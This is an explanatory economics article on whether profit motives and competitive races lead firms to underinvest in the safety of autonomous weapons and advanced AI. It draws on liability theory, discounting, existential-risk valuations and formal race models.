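# Do profit incentives lead firms to underinvest in the safety of autonomous weapons and other dangerous technologies?

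## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) argue that companies will spend too little on the safety of autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. They reason that a company selling such a weapon earns its profit within a few years and keeps it, while the worst harms, if they come, arrive later and fall on other people, such as civilians near a target or, in the most extreme version of the argument, everyone alive. A company that weighs only its own gains and losses will therefore spend less on safety than it would if it also counted the harm to others.

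The Bumblebee, an attack drone that Ukrainian units fly against Russian forces, can carry out the rest of an attack alone once a human has selected a target, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*. A New York Times account, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, describes one such attack. Russian jammers had made earlier drones crash by cutting their radio link. The Bumblebee's pilot found the building he wanted in the camera picture, locked on to it and flipped a switch, and the drone flew down without further guidance. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt founded the company behind it, now named Perennial Autonomy, and Janes reports that a US military task force ordered a second version in January 2026.

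DroneXL (2026), a trade publication summarising the Times's reporting, puts the hit rate of Schmidt's drones at over 70 percent. That figure measures performance but doesn't show where the drones that miss end up, and much safety work concerns those misses. For a drone like this one, such work might include testing what happens when a bus drives in front of the target, or developing a way to call off the attack after the radio link is lost.

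### Which weapons count as autonomous

The Bumblebee does not quite meet the usual definition of an autonomous weapon. The US Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by ..." (DefenseScoop, 2023). This includes weapons that a human supervises and can override, as long as they need no further input to attack. The Congressional Research Service points out that the definition depends on the operator's role and has little to do with how sophisticated the technology is. A human picks the Bumblebee's target, so the drone falls into the department's "semi-autonomous" category, which Just Security roughly equates with what academics call a human in the loop. The 2012 version of the department's policy, since replaced, required designers of semi-autonomous drones to make sure that a drone that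 lost contact would not choose a new target by itself.

So whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends only on whether it chooses its own targets. Transformer notes that humans often stay involved because of hardware limits, but sometimes only because of a software choice. A manufacturer could therefore make some weapons autonomous with a software update. Many military drones are not autonomous weapons, since a person flies them and decides when they fire, and some autonomous weapons use no AI, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. Since the 1970s, navies have used radar-guided guns that fire on incoming missiles automatically.

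States have agreed on a description of autonomous weapons but not on a binding definition. A group of government experts, meeting under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, adopted a final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, as its chair told a later United Nations meeting. The report, which the UN's disarmament office (UNODA) lists among the group's documents, characterizes an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target with force without intervention by its human operator. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* says the text is not binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that in November the convention's members gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument, but no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

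The final version of the September text lost its references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, as well as to design and development, after Russia, the United States and other states insisted on changes, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). These are roughly the categories a manufacturer would use in a safety budget. States have agreed on roughly what an autonomous weapon is, but have left open how dependable it has to be.

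### Externalities, underinvestment and existential risk

An externality is a harm or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and so is missing from its price. The textbook case is smoke from a steel factory, which harms the neighbours but isn't reflected in the price the buyer and seller agree on. If an army buys a drone that hits the wrong house, the harm to the family inside is also an externality, because they had no part in the sale.

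Underinvestment in safety means spending below the level at which one more dollar would prevent exactly one dollar of expected harm to everyone affected. Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. The definition sets spending against the harm it could still prevent, so a large safety budget proves nothing by itself. Suppose a drone maker could run three series of trials, one after another, with these invented figures:

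| Trials | Cost | Expected harm prevented, to everyone | Part of that harm the firm would have borne |
|---|---|---|---|
| First series | $10m | $50m | $15m |
| Second series | $10m | $20m | $4m |
| Third series | $10m | $6m | $1m |

If everyone's losses are counted, the first two series are worth running and the third is not. The firm counts only its own losses, so it runs only the first. The $10m it spends may be a serious commitment, but it has still underinvested by $10m. A firm a hundred times larger could underinvest even after spending $1bn, and a firm that makes something harmless could spend nothing without underinvesting.

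Safety trials take time as well as money. Schmidt has argued, in remarks reported by Transformer, that two layers of drones, one for surveillance and one for attack, would make it "essentially impossible to invade a country by land". If he is right, people who never bought a drone would benefit from them, which is also an externality, and a year's delay would harm people. The right level of safety spending is therefore well short of "as much as possible". Anyone who wants to show underinvestment has to estimate the third column of the table, which for a new weapon is mostly guesswork.

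The guesswork is worst for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential, such as an irreversible worldwide tyranny. Very small probabilities matter because the harm is so large. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, not counting the generations that would never be born. Nobody could detect a tenfold error in that probability, yet it would change the estimate to 800 or 80,000 deaths.

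### The argument step by step

With these terms in place, the claim comes apart into five steps.

1. The weapons are profitable soon. Transformer cites an estimate of almost $18bn for a single year's spending on autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon has offered a $100m prize for drone swarms that obey voice commands.
2. Much of the harm falls on outsiders: civilians, the citizens of other states, people not yet born.
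3. Neither courts nor buyers make the firm pay for that harm. A court could do so by awarding damages, a buyer by refusing unsafe weapons or by paying more for safe ones.
4. Rivalry adds pressure. A firm that spends another year on trials may lose the contract to one that does not.
5. Some of the harm could be existential.

A critic can reject one step of the argument and keep the rest. The argument depends mostly on the premise that nobody makes the firm pay for the harm it does to others. If a court or a customer charged the manufacturer the full cost of each accident, even a greedy firm would spend the right amount on safety. Competition makes the problem worse, but a company with no competitors would also underinvest as long as others bore the losses. Existential harm raises the stakes without changing the direction of the incentive, though it also rules out one remedy, since no court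 would be left to award damages.

Delay is a separate issue from who gets hurt, although statements of the claim usually mention both. A firm that knew it would have to pay in twenty years might still neglect the danger if today's managers expect to retire in five.

Armies have selfish reasons to demand some kinds of safety in the weapons they buy, because they want to hit the intended target and their own soldiers stand nearby. They have less reason to demand protection for civilians in another country, and probably less still to demand safeguards against designs leaking to armed groups or two countries' automated defences setting each other off. If the claim is right, underinvestment should be worst for those last two risks, and mild or absent for basic reliability.

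### Who has made the claim

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, contains one of the clearest statements of the claim. It describes a corporate race and a military race. In the corporate race, they wrote, those who profit most from an activity have an incentive to disregard harm to others, and intense competition makes companies chase short-term profit "even if it poses a societal risk in the long term". They expected this pressure to push even firms that wanted to take more care into doing the same. They discussed autonomous weapons under the military race, in which states hand more and more decisions to machines because they fear that rivals will do so first. They thought the weapons "may serve as an on-ramp to catastrophes" through accidents, misuse, loss of control or a greater readiness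 to go to war, but did not call them a catastrophe in themselves.

The claim about weapon makers combines these two halves, but they are less closely connected than they appear. The corporate half is about companies that sell search engines, cars and pesticides, while the military half is about governments, whose reasoning does not involve profit. In one hypothetical example, leaders accept a 10 percent chance of losing control of superhuman AI weapons because they see a 99 percent chance of losing a war without them.

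The evidence is also dated. For the AI industry, Hendrycks and colleagues cited the February 2023 launch of Microsoft's AI search engine, where the company's chief executive announced that a race was starting, and an internal email in which a Microsoft executive urged speed. Their other examples were older disasters: the Ford Pinto, two Boeing crashes and the gas leak at Bhopal. People remember these cases because they ended badly, so they can't be used to estimate how often competing firms avoid disaster.

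The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) makes a more cautious version of the claim. It belongs to a series that governments set in motion at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. The report covers general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as chatbots that can do many different tasks, so its conclusions apply to weapons only by analogy. A group of 96 experts, chaired by Bengio, gave several reasons to expect underinvestment. Many harms from AI are externalities, like pollution. Firms neglect consequences that come long after the actions that cause them, and uncertainty about the harm makes it hard to say how much prevention is enough.

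The remaining reason concerns market structure. By the experts' figures, training the language model GPT-4 cost an estimated $40m, while answering one query costs a few cents. When the first copy is so expensive and later copies are nearly free, the leading firm can take most of the market, and a firm may secure the lead by testing less thoroughly. This argument applies poorly to drones, because every drone needs a motor, a battery and a warhead even if its software costs little to copy, and armies tend to keep more than one supplier. The points about externalities and delay apply to drones much better.

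The experts acknowledged that "direct studies of safety investment in the AI market are currently lacking" and that empirical evidence on neglected long-term harms was scarce. They relied instead on economic theory and studies of other industries, including early commercial aviation.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), who wrote the next edition, listed the problem under "market failures" and said only that market dynamics "may create a mismatch" between what suits companies and what suits society. They argued that the incentive to invest in safety weakens when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to a source. When an autonomous weapon kills the wrong person in a war zone, the harm could easily be hard to trace. They added that legal responsibility for AI harms remains unclear, partly because developers, application builders and users share it. They also noted that several leading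 developers had voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but that there was limited evidence so far on how well these work over time.

### Where the disagreement lies

Bengio and his co-authors raised one objection in the 2025 edition itself. They allowed that releasing risky products can damage a company's reputation and its users' trust, so over the long run firms may have more reason to invest in safety than short-term competition would suggest. This is plausible for a company with millions of customers who read the news, but if a company has one large customer, the incentive depends on which risks that customer notices and objects to.

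Another objection is that at least one company has turned down business on safety grounds. In early 2026 Anthropic, an AI developer, refused to give the US military unrestricted use of its models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that such systems "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", Transformer reports. The defence secretary quickly responded by ordering officials to designate the firm a supply chain risk. Supporters of the claim would answer that OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours.

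The objection that matters most for remedies is that safety will suffer because of rivalry between governments, not because of profit. Transformer describes autonomous weapons as a prisoner's dilemma among several players, in which everyone keeps building because no one trusts the others to stop. A state arsenal with no owners to enrich would be under just as much pressure. If rivalry is the main cause, the word "profit" in the claim is a distraction, and fines and lawsuits that change a firm's profits will achieve little.

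### What each kind of evidence can show

No one has measured the gap directly, so the case rests on several kinds of indirect evidence, each of which bears on different steps of the argument. Economists can use formal models to work out when a firm spends too little and how rivals change the answer, but they need other evidence to establish whether those conditions hold in the arms market. Laboratory experimenters can vary competition while holding everything else fixed, which makes cause and effect unusually clear. However, their subjects are mostly individuals playing for small sums, while weapons companies are organizations with far more money at stake.

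Statistical studies of airlines, mines or hospitals use data on real firms and real injuries. They work best where accidents are common enough to count, so they provide the least evidence about rare disasters. Case histories can cover those disasters and often preserve the memos and budgets behind a decision, but historians seldom write about cases where no accident happened. Researchers can settle whether anyone makes the manufacturer of an autonomous weapon pay for harm only by studying the law and the record of the arms market, and much of that record is secret. There are no past cases of existential harm to count. Researchers can trace possible paths from a weapon to a catastrophe and estimate how likely each step is, but those estimates remain judgments.

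## Theory: why one firm may spend too little on safety

Economists who study accidents usually begin with a party that might harm others and can spend money to make the harm less likely. In *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, Shavell (2002) used an invented example in which an accident would cause losses of 100 and the party can take no care, moderate care or high care.

| Care | Cost of care | Chance of accident | Expected loss | Total cost to society |
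|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 15% | 15 | 15 |
| Moderate | 3 | 10% | 10 | 13 |
| High | 6 | 8% | 8 | 14 |

Moderate care is best for society. High care costs 3 more and reduces accident costs by only 2. If nobody makes the injurer pay for accidents, its only cost is the cost of care, so it takes no care and society bears a total cost of 15. If a court makes it pay for every accident, its costs become those in the last column, and it chooses moderate care even if it has no concern for the victims.

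### The condition for enough care

In the general version of the model, a firm can spend any amount of money *x* on care. The probability of an accident, *p(x)*, falls as *x* rises, but each further dollar reduces it by less than the one before. An accident would do harm *H* to everyone combined, and the firm expects to pay *L* if one happens. The firm chooses *x* to minimise *x + p(x)L*, but the best choice for society minimises *x + p(x)H*.

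Write *p′(x)* for the change in the probability when the firm spends one more dollar, which is a negative number. The firm stops spending when the last dollar saves it exactly one dollar:

1 + *p′(x)L* = 0, or −*p′(x)* = 1/*L*.

The same reasoning gives −*p′(x)* = 1/*H* for society. If *L* equals *H*, the two conditions are identical and the firm spends the right amount. If *L* is smaller than *H*, then 1/*L* is larger than 1/*H*, and the firm stops spending while another dollar would still prevent more than a dollar of harm.

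Suppose that an accident would cause $10bn of harm, that its probability starts at 10 percent, and that each $10m spent on safety halves it. A firm that expected to pay for all the harm would spend about $61m, reducing the probability to 0.14 percent. If it expected to pay only $500m, it would spend about $18m, leaving the probability at 2.9 percent, about twenty times as high.

A state arsenal would make the same choice as the second firm if its managers had to answer only for losses to their own budget. The gap in safety spending comes from the difference between *L* and *H*, so the theoretical case for underinvestment depends on why a firm would expect to pay less than the cost of the harm it causes.

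How much a firm spends on safety depends partly on the liability rule. Under strict liability, a firm pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than a court thinks it should have. Shavell showed that either rule leads to the right level of care if courts have good information. But under a negligence rule, a firm has little reason to spend on care that no court will notice. For example, a court can check whether a drone maker ran the standard trials, but it can hardly check how hard the engineers looked for rare failures.

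The other weakness is that people who take proper care may still do too much of a dangerous activity. Shavell's example is a man who walks a dog that may bite. Keeping it on a leash is the right level of care and costs him the equivalent of 3 per walk, but each walk still causes expected harm of 10 to other people. He values the first walk at 40, the second at 20 and the third at 9. Under strict liability he stops after two, because a third would cost him 13. Under negligence he takes the third walk, because he has leashed the dog and owes nothing if it bites. By the same logic, a weapon maker that met every standard of care could still sell too many weapons, since it wouldn't pay for the harm that remained.

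### A firm that cannot pay

Even strict liability fails when the harm exceeds everything the injurer owns. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, pointed out that someone with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000, since either would take all they have. Companies face the same limit. Suppose a safety measure costs $10m and would cut the chance of a $10bn accident by one percentage point. The measure would reduce expected harm to society by $100m. But a firm with $500m in assets can't lose more than that, so the measure would reduce its expected loss by only $5m, and it declines. The measure would pay for itself only if the firm had more than $1bn in assets.

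Whether a firm is judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages it owes, depends on its size relative to the harm. A large arms manufacturer could pay for a drone strike on the wrong house, and probably for a hundred such strikes. A start-up with one product and borrowed money might not survive the first lawsuit. No company could pay for the damage from a war or an existential catastrophe.

A firm in this position may also take on projects that it should avoid. In Shavell's example, an electricity company has only $100 million to lose, so it builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses. It may then spend too little on the plant's safety.

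A negligence rule does better here than strict liability. Suppose the $10m measure would cut the chance of the accident from 3 percent to 2 percent. Under strict liability, the firm's expected payment falls from $15m to $10m, a saving of only $5m, so the firm doesn't buy the measure. Under negligence, if a court would treat the measure as sufficient care, buying it reduces the expected payment from $15m to zero, so the firm buys it. However, this result relies on a simplification. MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, noted that Shavell treated care as something that doesn't cost money. Companies generally pay for safety out of the same assets that a court could seize, so the result may differ for them.

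A firm with few assets has little reason to buy liability insurance, even though an insurer could cover the full loss and charge careless firms more. If someone with $30,000 insures against a $100,000 liability, 70% of the premium pays for losses that would otherwise have fallen on the victims. Lawmakers can make insurance compulsory, a remedy Shavell (2005) analysed in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*. But compulsory insurance improves care only when the insurer can observe what the firm does. An insurer that can't tell a careful firm from a careless one must charge both the same premium, so neither gains by being careful.

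A rich firm can also escape payment because nobody sues it successfully. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan proposed separating this problem from insolvency, because earlier writers had often conflated them. When both occur, their effects multiply. If the firm with $500m had only a one-in-five chance of having to pay, the safety measure would save it $1m instead of $5m. If that chance were close to zero, it would make no difference how much the firm owned. Victims in a war zone may never learn which company made the weapon, and even when they do, US law shields some military contractors from liability.

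The model assumes that a firm cares only about its expected costs, but many firms don't behave that way. Economists have looked for the judgment-proof effect in industries such as oil and chemicals.

### Harm that comes late

A loss in twenty years matters less to a firm than the same loss today, because the firm can invest the money in the meantime. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, $500m payable in twenty years is worth about $74m today. The $10m safety measure therefore saves the firm about $0.7m, compared with $5m when the accident was imminent. If society discounts at 3 percent, its saving falls from $100m to about $55m, and the firm's share of the benefit falls from 1/20 to about 1/75.

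Delay widens the gap in this example only because the firm uses a higher discount rate than society. If both used the same rate, both savings would shrink in proportion and the firm would still bear a twentieth of the harm. Delay also weakens the incentive because in twenty years the company may have closed, and the engineers who knew about the defect may have retired or forgotten it.

The managers who decide on safety spending can also avoid bearing the full loss from an accident. A company can dismiss a manager whose decision cost it $500m, but it can't collect $500m from her, so she is judgment-proof even if the company isn't. Shavell studied companies' limited power to punish their staff in *The Optimal Level of Corporate Liability*. A manager whose bonus depends on this year's profit has even less reason to worry about an accident that might happen years later.

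Share prices, however, give managers a reason to prevent distant harms. If investors expect a company to pay heavy damages in 2046, its shares should be worth less today, and a manager who owns shares loses money now. But this works only if investors know about the danger and believe the company will have to pay for it. Neither seems likely for a classified weapon or a risk that nobody has observed before.

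Some of the people who could suffer from today's decisions have not been born. In *The economics of human extinction*, a 2026 lecture published by the Australian Treasury, the Australian economist and politician Andrew Leigh argued that future people cannot vote, buy insurance, sue for damages or pay anyone now alive to protect them, so they have no market in which to show what their survival is worth to them. He also warned against discounting lives the way firms discount money. A discount rate of 5 percent a year implies that Christopher Columbus's life counts for more than the lives of all eight billion people alive today.

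How much this adds to the case depends on a question in ethics. According to the total view, adding happy people makes the world better, so extinction destroys enormous value beyond the lives of those it kills. According to person-affecting views, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, and people who never exist lose nothing. Leigh favoured giving future lives some weight. Someone who gives them none can still argue that firms neglect existential risk, but only from the harm to people alive today.

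Leigh also argued that firms and states build dangerous capabilities faster than defences against them, because the builder of a capability keeps most of the profit or strategic advantage, while much of the benefit of a safeguard goes to rivals and later generations. His main examples were advanced AI and engineered pandemics. The argument applies less clearly to weapons, since armed forces pay well for some defences, such as automatic naval guns.

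### Developers would die too

Some critics argue that the problem is not externalities but ignorance, because nobody can predict what a powerful new technology will do over several decades. An existential catastrophe would kill or ruin the people who caused it along with everyone else, so on this view a rational developer who understood the risk would already have the strongest possible reason to be careful.

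AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), written primarily by Katja Grace, argues that a person can dread extinction and still have good selfish reasons to risk it. In one of her examples, someone must choose between deploying the largest AI model yet built and trying to stop the project. They think there is a 1 percent chance that this model will become a threat to humanity. They care a great deal about humanity's future, but not ten times as much as about their career. They deploy the model because stopping the project would badly damage their career and remove only a 1 percent risk to that future.

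Suppose a project has a 0.1 percent chance of killing everyone. The expected death toll is eight million of the world's eight billion people, but the person who approves the project bears an expected loss of only a thousandth of one life. US government agencies value a statistical life at around $10m when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost, so her expected loss is about $10,000. If she values a spouse and three children as highly as herself, it rises to $50,000. An executive who expects to make $1m from the project would approve it.

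So the objection fails for small risks, even though the decision-maker and the victims share the same fate. It is stronger when the risk is large and near. By the same arithmetic, a 10 percent chance of dying next year would cost the executive at least $1m, and many people would refuse such a gamble at any price. Grace noted that AI catastrophes might come decades after the decisions that led to them, by which time the decision-maker would have had most of the benefit. She added that a person who expects others to go ahead anyway has even less reason to hold back, though that point is about how rivals affect each other.

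Another calculation suggests that self-interest might not prevent even large gambles. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, asked what chance of extinction people should accept in return for AI that raised economic growth to 10 percent a year. The answer depends on how quickly extra wealth loses its value to them. According to his August 2025 slides, people for whom it loses value slowly would accept a 33 percent chance of everyone dying, while those for whom it loses value faster would accept 2 percent or less. If AI also halved the ordinary death rate, even the second group would accept around 25 percent. Jones wondered whether entrepreneurs might be less averse to risk than most people. If they are, sharing the danger would restrain them less.

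The critics are right that ignorance and externalities call for different remedies. A tax or a fine can correct an externality, but finding out how two automated defence systems will react to each other takes research. In practice the two problems are hard to separate, because a company has little reason to fund that research unless it expects to pay for accidents.

### How much would selfish people spend?

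Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, tried to estimate the right amount of spending without counting future generations. He valued a life at $10m, which makes avoiding a 1 percent chance of death worth $100,000 to each American, more than a year's gross domestic product (GDP) per person, about $85,000. He compared this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP when facing a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent.

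His model also accounts for how effective the spending would be. In the baseline case, AI has a 1 percent chance of causing human extinction at the end of ten years, and safety work could remove at most half of that risk. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, bringing the risk down to 0.75 percent. On these assumptions, Jones found that the optimal spending was 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade. Halving the initial risk lowered the figure to 8.3 percent, and counting one future generation, as large as the present one, raised it to 29.5 percent.

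Most of the inputs were guesses, so Jones varied them across ten million simulations. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, and it was at least 1 percent in about 65 percent of the runs. In a third of the runs it was zero, mostly because the risk was very small or safety work achieved very little. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, quoted Jones as saying he couldn't give the exact number.

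The percentages appear too high even on Jones's own assumptions. He put the value of removing all the removable risk at about 60 percent of one year's GDP. Spending 15.8 percent a year for ten years comes to 158 percent of a year's GDP, and in his model it removes only two-thirds of that risk. The likely explanation is that the model measures the value of life in years of consumption but safety spending in decades of GDP. If both were measured in years, the first dollar spent in the baseline case would prevent only about 40 cents' worth of expected deaths, and the best amount to spend would be zero.

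A more modest claim could still hold after this correction. Jones also says in his slides that it is easy to justify spending a third of 1 percent of GDP, which is about $100bn, or roughly $300 per American. At $10m per life, that spending would be worthwhile if it lowered each person's chance of death by 3 in 100,000, about a three-hundredth of the 1 percent risk he assumed. In his baseline, he assumes that $100bn would achieve less than half of that reduction. The first dollars spent on a neglected problem may do much more good than later ones, but nobody has measured how much risk $100bn of AI safety research would remove.

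If the risk is near 1 percent and cheap ways to reduce it exist, the calculation supports the view that society spends too little on AI safety. It also shows that the case for caution needn't depend on concern for people who don't yet exist. But the calculation is "selfish" only in an unusual sense, because in Jones's model a whole population decides, pays and benefits together. If a single company paid for the same research, its staff and owners would be a tiny fraction of the people protected. Jones wrote that the actions of AI companies have "huge externalities" and asked whether governments should tax the chips used for AI to fund safety research. His estimates concern AI that could cause extinction and don't directly apply to spending on autonomous weapons.

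### When a firm would take enough care

The theory predicts that a selfish firm will spend the right amount on safety under some conditions. The most general of these conditions is full liability, which requires that victims can identify and sue the firm, courts award damages equal to the harm, and the firm has enough money or insurance to pay. The firm's prices then rise to cover the expected damages. Shavell expected this to improve buyers' choices too, because a dangerous product would cost more than a safe one.

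Even without a court, buyers who know the risks can give a firm a reason to make its product safer if they are the people at risk. Suppose a drone has a 1 percent chance of turning back and destroying the $1m launcher that fired it. An army that knows this will pay $10,000 less for each drone, so the maker gains by spending $5,000 per drone to fix the fault. If the drone instead has the same chance of destroying a $1m building across the border, an army that cares only about its own losses will not ask for a discount, and the maker has no financial reason to fix the fault.

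A buyer who doesn't know about a defect beforehand may still discover it in use, and the risk of losing repeat sales can give the seller a reason to fix it. Suppose a firm earns $40m a year from one army, which is worth about $400m today at a 10 percent discount rate. If a hidden fault has a 5 percent chance of driving the army to another supplier, the expected loss is $20m, so a $2m repair is worthwhile. The firm could also lose customers who have only heard about the failure.

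The threat of losing customers is limited because a firm's value already includes its future sales. If a company worth $500m in total causes a $10bn accident, it loses at most $500m, whether a court takes its assets or its customers leave. Reputation should therefore work well against frequent failures that buyers can see, such as drones that crash on launch, but it adds almost no incentive to prevent a rare disaster that would bankrupt the firm anyway.

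In theory, firms can also take too much care. Shavell noted that if courts sometimes make mistakes, a firm may exceed the legal standard to avoid being wrongly found negligent. A company might also spend too much on preventing visible accidents if its customers overreact to them. The same company could still spend too little on preventing accidents that are unlikely to be reported, such as a crash in a remote village.

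## Theory: how rival firms change each other's spending on safety

A firm deciding whether to adopt a safety measure compares its cost with the damages it would avoid, and a firm with rivals also has to consider how the measure would change its chance of winning business. Suppose two companies are bidding for a contract that would bring the winner $50m in profit, and one of them is considering an extra series of trials for $1m. If the trials delay its drone enough to lower its chance of winning by two percentage points, they cost another $1m in expected profit, so they are worth running only if they save the firm at least $2m in damages. If the buyer prefers a well-tested drone and the trials raise the firm's chance by one point, their net cost is only $0.5m. If both companies have to run the same trials, neither's chance of winning changes and the cost to each is $1m.

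Call the profit from winning *W*, and write *q′(x)* for the change in the firm's chance of winning when it spends one more dollar on safety and its rivals do nothing. With *p* and *L* as before, the firm stops spending when

−*p′(x)L* = 1 − *q′(x)W*.

The left side is how much the last dollar of safety spending reduces expected damages, and the right side is that dollar's effective cost to the firm. Rivalry reduces safety spending if *q′* is negative and increases it if *q′* is positive. Most economists who model races to build AI assume *q′* is negative, because safety work uses time or computing power that could have gone into getting ahead. The result can be a race to the bottom, in which each rival cuts safety to keep up with the others until all are less safe than they would jointly choose to be.

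### Skill, safety and hostility

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, so a winner that chose a safety level of 0.7 has a 30 percent risk of disaster.

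A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. The *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are *n* teams and none of them knows how skilled anyone is, itself included. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Taking the win from a rival is worth *se*, because the AI works with probability *s* and the team values its own success *e* more than the rival's. On the other hand, the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now runs *ε* more risk. The two effects balance when *se*/*µ* = 1/*n*, so

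*s* = *µ*/(*en*),

or full safety if that comes to more than 1. More teams and more hostility both reduce safety. A higher *µ* increases it, because a team gains little by cutting corners in a race that skill mostly decides.

Armstrong and his co-authors also worked out what happens when teams know more. If each team knows its own skill, the weak ones cut safety to make up for it. If everyone knows everyone's skill, the best team always wins, and it is only as careful as its lead over the second team allows. Their formulas give these risks of disaster when *µ* is 2:

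| What the teams know | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own skill | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

The risk is lowest in every column when teams know nothing about skill levels, which surprised the three researchers. They also found that adding teams, which usually raises the risk, can lower it when teams know only their own skill and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and the winner among many teams is seldom weak. With *µ* at 4 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 percent.

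Each team cuts safety because it counts the prize it might take from its rivals as a gain. The teams do this even though a disaster gives every team the worst possible payoff and they would all be better off if they all chose full safety. This incentive to cut safety does not depend on harm to outsiders.

Some of the results depend on the extreme assumption that even the smallest lead guarantees victory. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022, preliminary draft) assumes instead that a lead only improves a team's odds. Teams in this model are generally more careful because cutting corners gains them less. Making every team's skill public often makes the race safer too, because teams that discover they are far apart compete less, although those that discover they are close still cut corners.

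They also considered the case where the losers' systems can cause harm. Risk then rises the more overall safety depends on the losers. This is partly because the teams that fall behind tend to be the ones that took less care, and partly because each team can rely on the others to do the safety work. For weapons, this case seems more realistic than one where only the winner's system matters, since an army may field drones from several companies and any of them can malfunction.

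### Safety as a collective action problem

In a collective action problem, everyone would gain if all cooperated, but each has a reason not to. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who were all at OpenAI at the time, applied this idea to AI companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They believed that many companies would prefer a level of risk closer to what is best for society, but that competition gives each a reason to move faster than it would like.

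Askell and her co-authors expected cooperation to be easier when companies trust each other, when all gain a lot from it, when all lose heavily if it fails, when a company that cooperates alone loses little, and when a company that cheats gains little. Two of these conditions depend on how large the advantage of being ahead is, and they were not sure that it is large, since a company that enters a market late can copy the leader's research, learn what customers want and wait for regulators to settle the rules. They described their paper as an analysis of pessimistic scenarios in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage. They also pointed out that the race may have no finishing line, in which case a company far ahead has less reason to trade safety for speed.

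Whether an agreement can last depends on what each side would do if it trusted the other to keep it. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so trust doesn't help. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, argues that a sufficiently dangerous race has a different structure. If one side pauses, the other could build a superhuman AI alone. It would lose control of the AI with probability *d* and otherwise win. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, building the AI is a bad gamble whenever *d* exceeds 10 percent.

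Above that threshold, the race becomes a stag hunt, a game in which each side prefers to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. Mutual pausing and mutual racing are therefore both stable. An agreement to pause then holds without punishment, provided each side is confident that the other is complying.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can advance faster than safety knowledge does. Under some conditions, racing forever and keeping pace with safety are both stable outcomes. Faster progress in safety, a higher risk of disaster and more patient firms all favour keeping pace. A firm that is ahead may pause and let its rival catch up if safety is close behind, but it races forever if safety is far behind. According to a later summary of their work, firms find it harder to hold back when they can hide their capabilities.

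### Racing for a prize with a negative value

Companies sometimes continue a race they wish nobody had started. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) modelled firms competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance that AGI ends in "doom".

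Splitting the same total resources among more firms makes the race more dangerous, because each firm has more rivals to beat and so puts a larger share of its resources into speed. AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe. The expected value of reaching AGI falls as the number of firms grows, and the firms keep racing even beyond the critical number at which it becomes negative.

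An example with invented numbers shows how this can be rational. A company values winning at 100 and a catastrophe at −500, and the first AGI has a 20 percent chance of causing one. Building AGI first is then worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 500 = −20, so a company with no rivals would stay out. But suppose a rival is going to build AGI regardless. If the company stays out, its expected payoff is −100, because it faces the same 20 percent risk with no chance of the prize. If it joins and has an even chance of winning, its expected payoff rises to −60. So it joins, although it would have preferred that both stay out and get zero.

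Dziuda gave much the same explanation to UChicago Harris (2026), her school's news page, saying that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well hope to be the winner. Bueno de Mesquita added that this may explain why some AI executives call for regulation while investing billions in development. They could be acting out of self-interest, since rules for the whole industry would relieve the pressure on their own firms.

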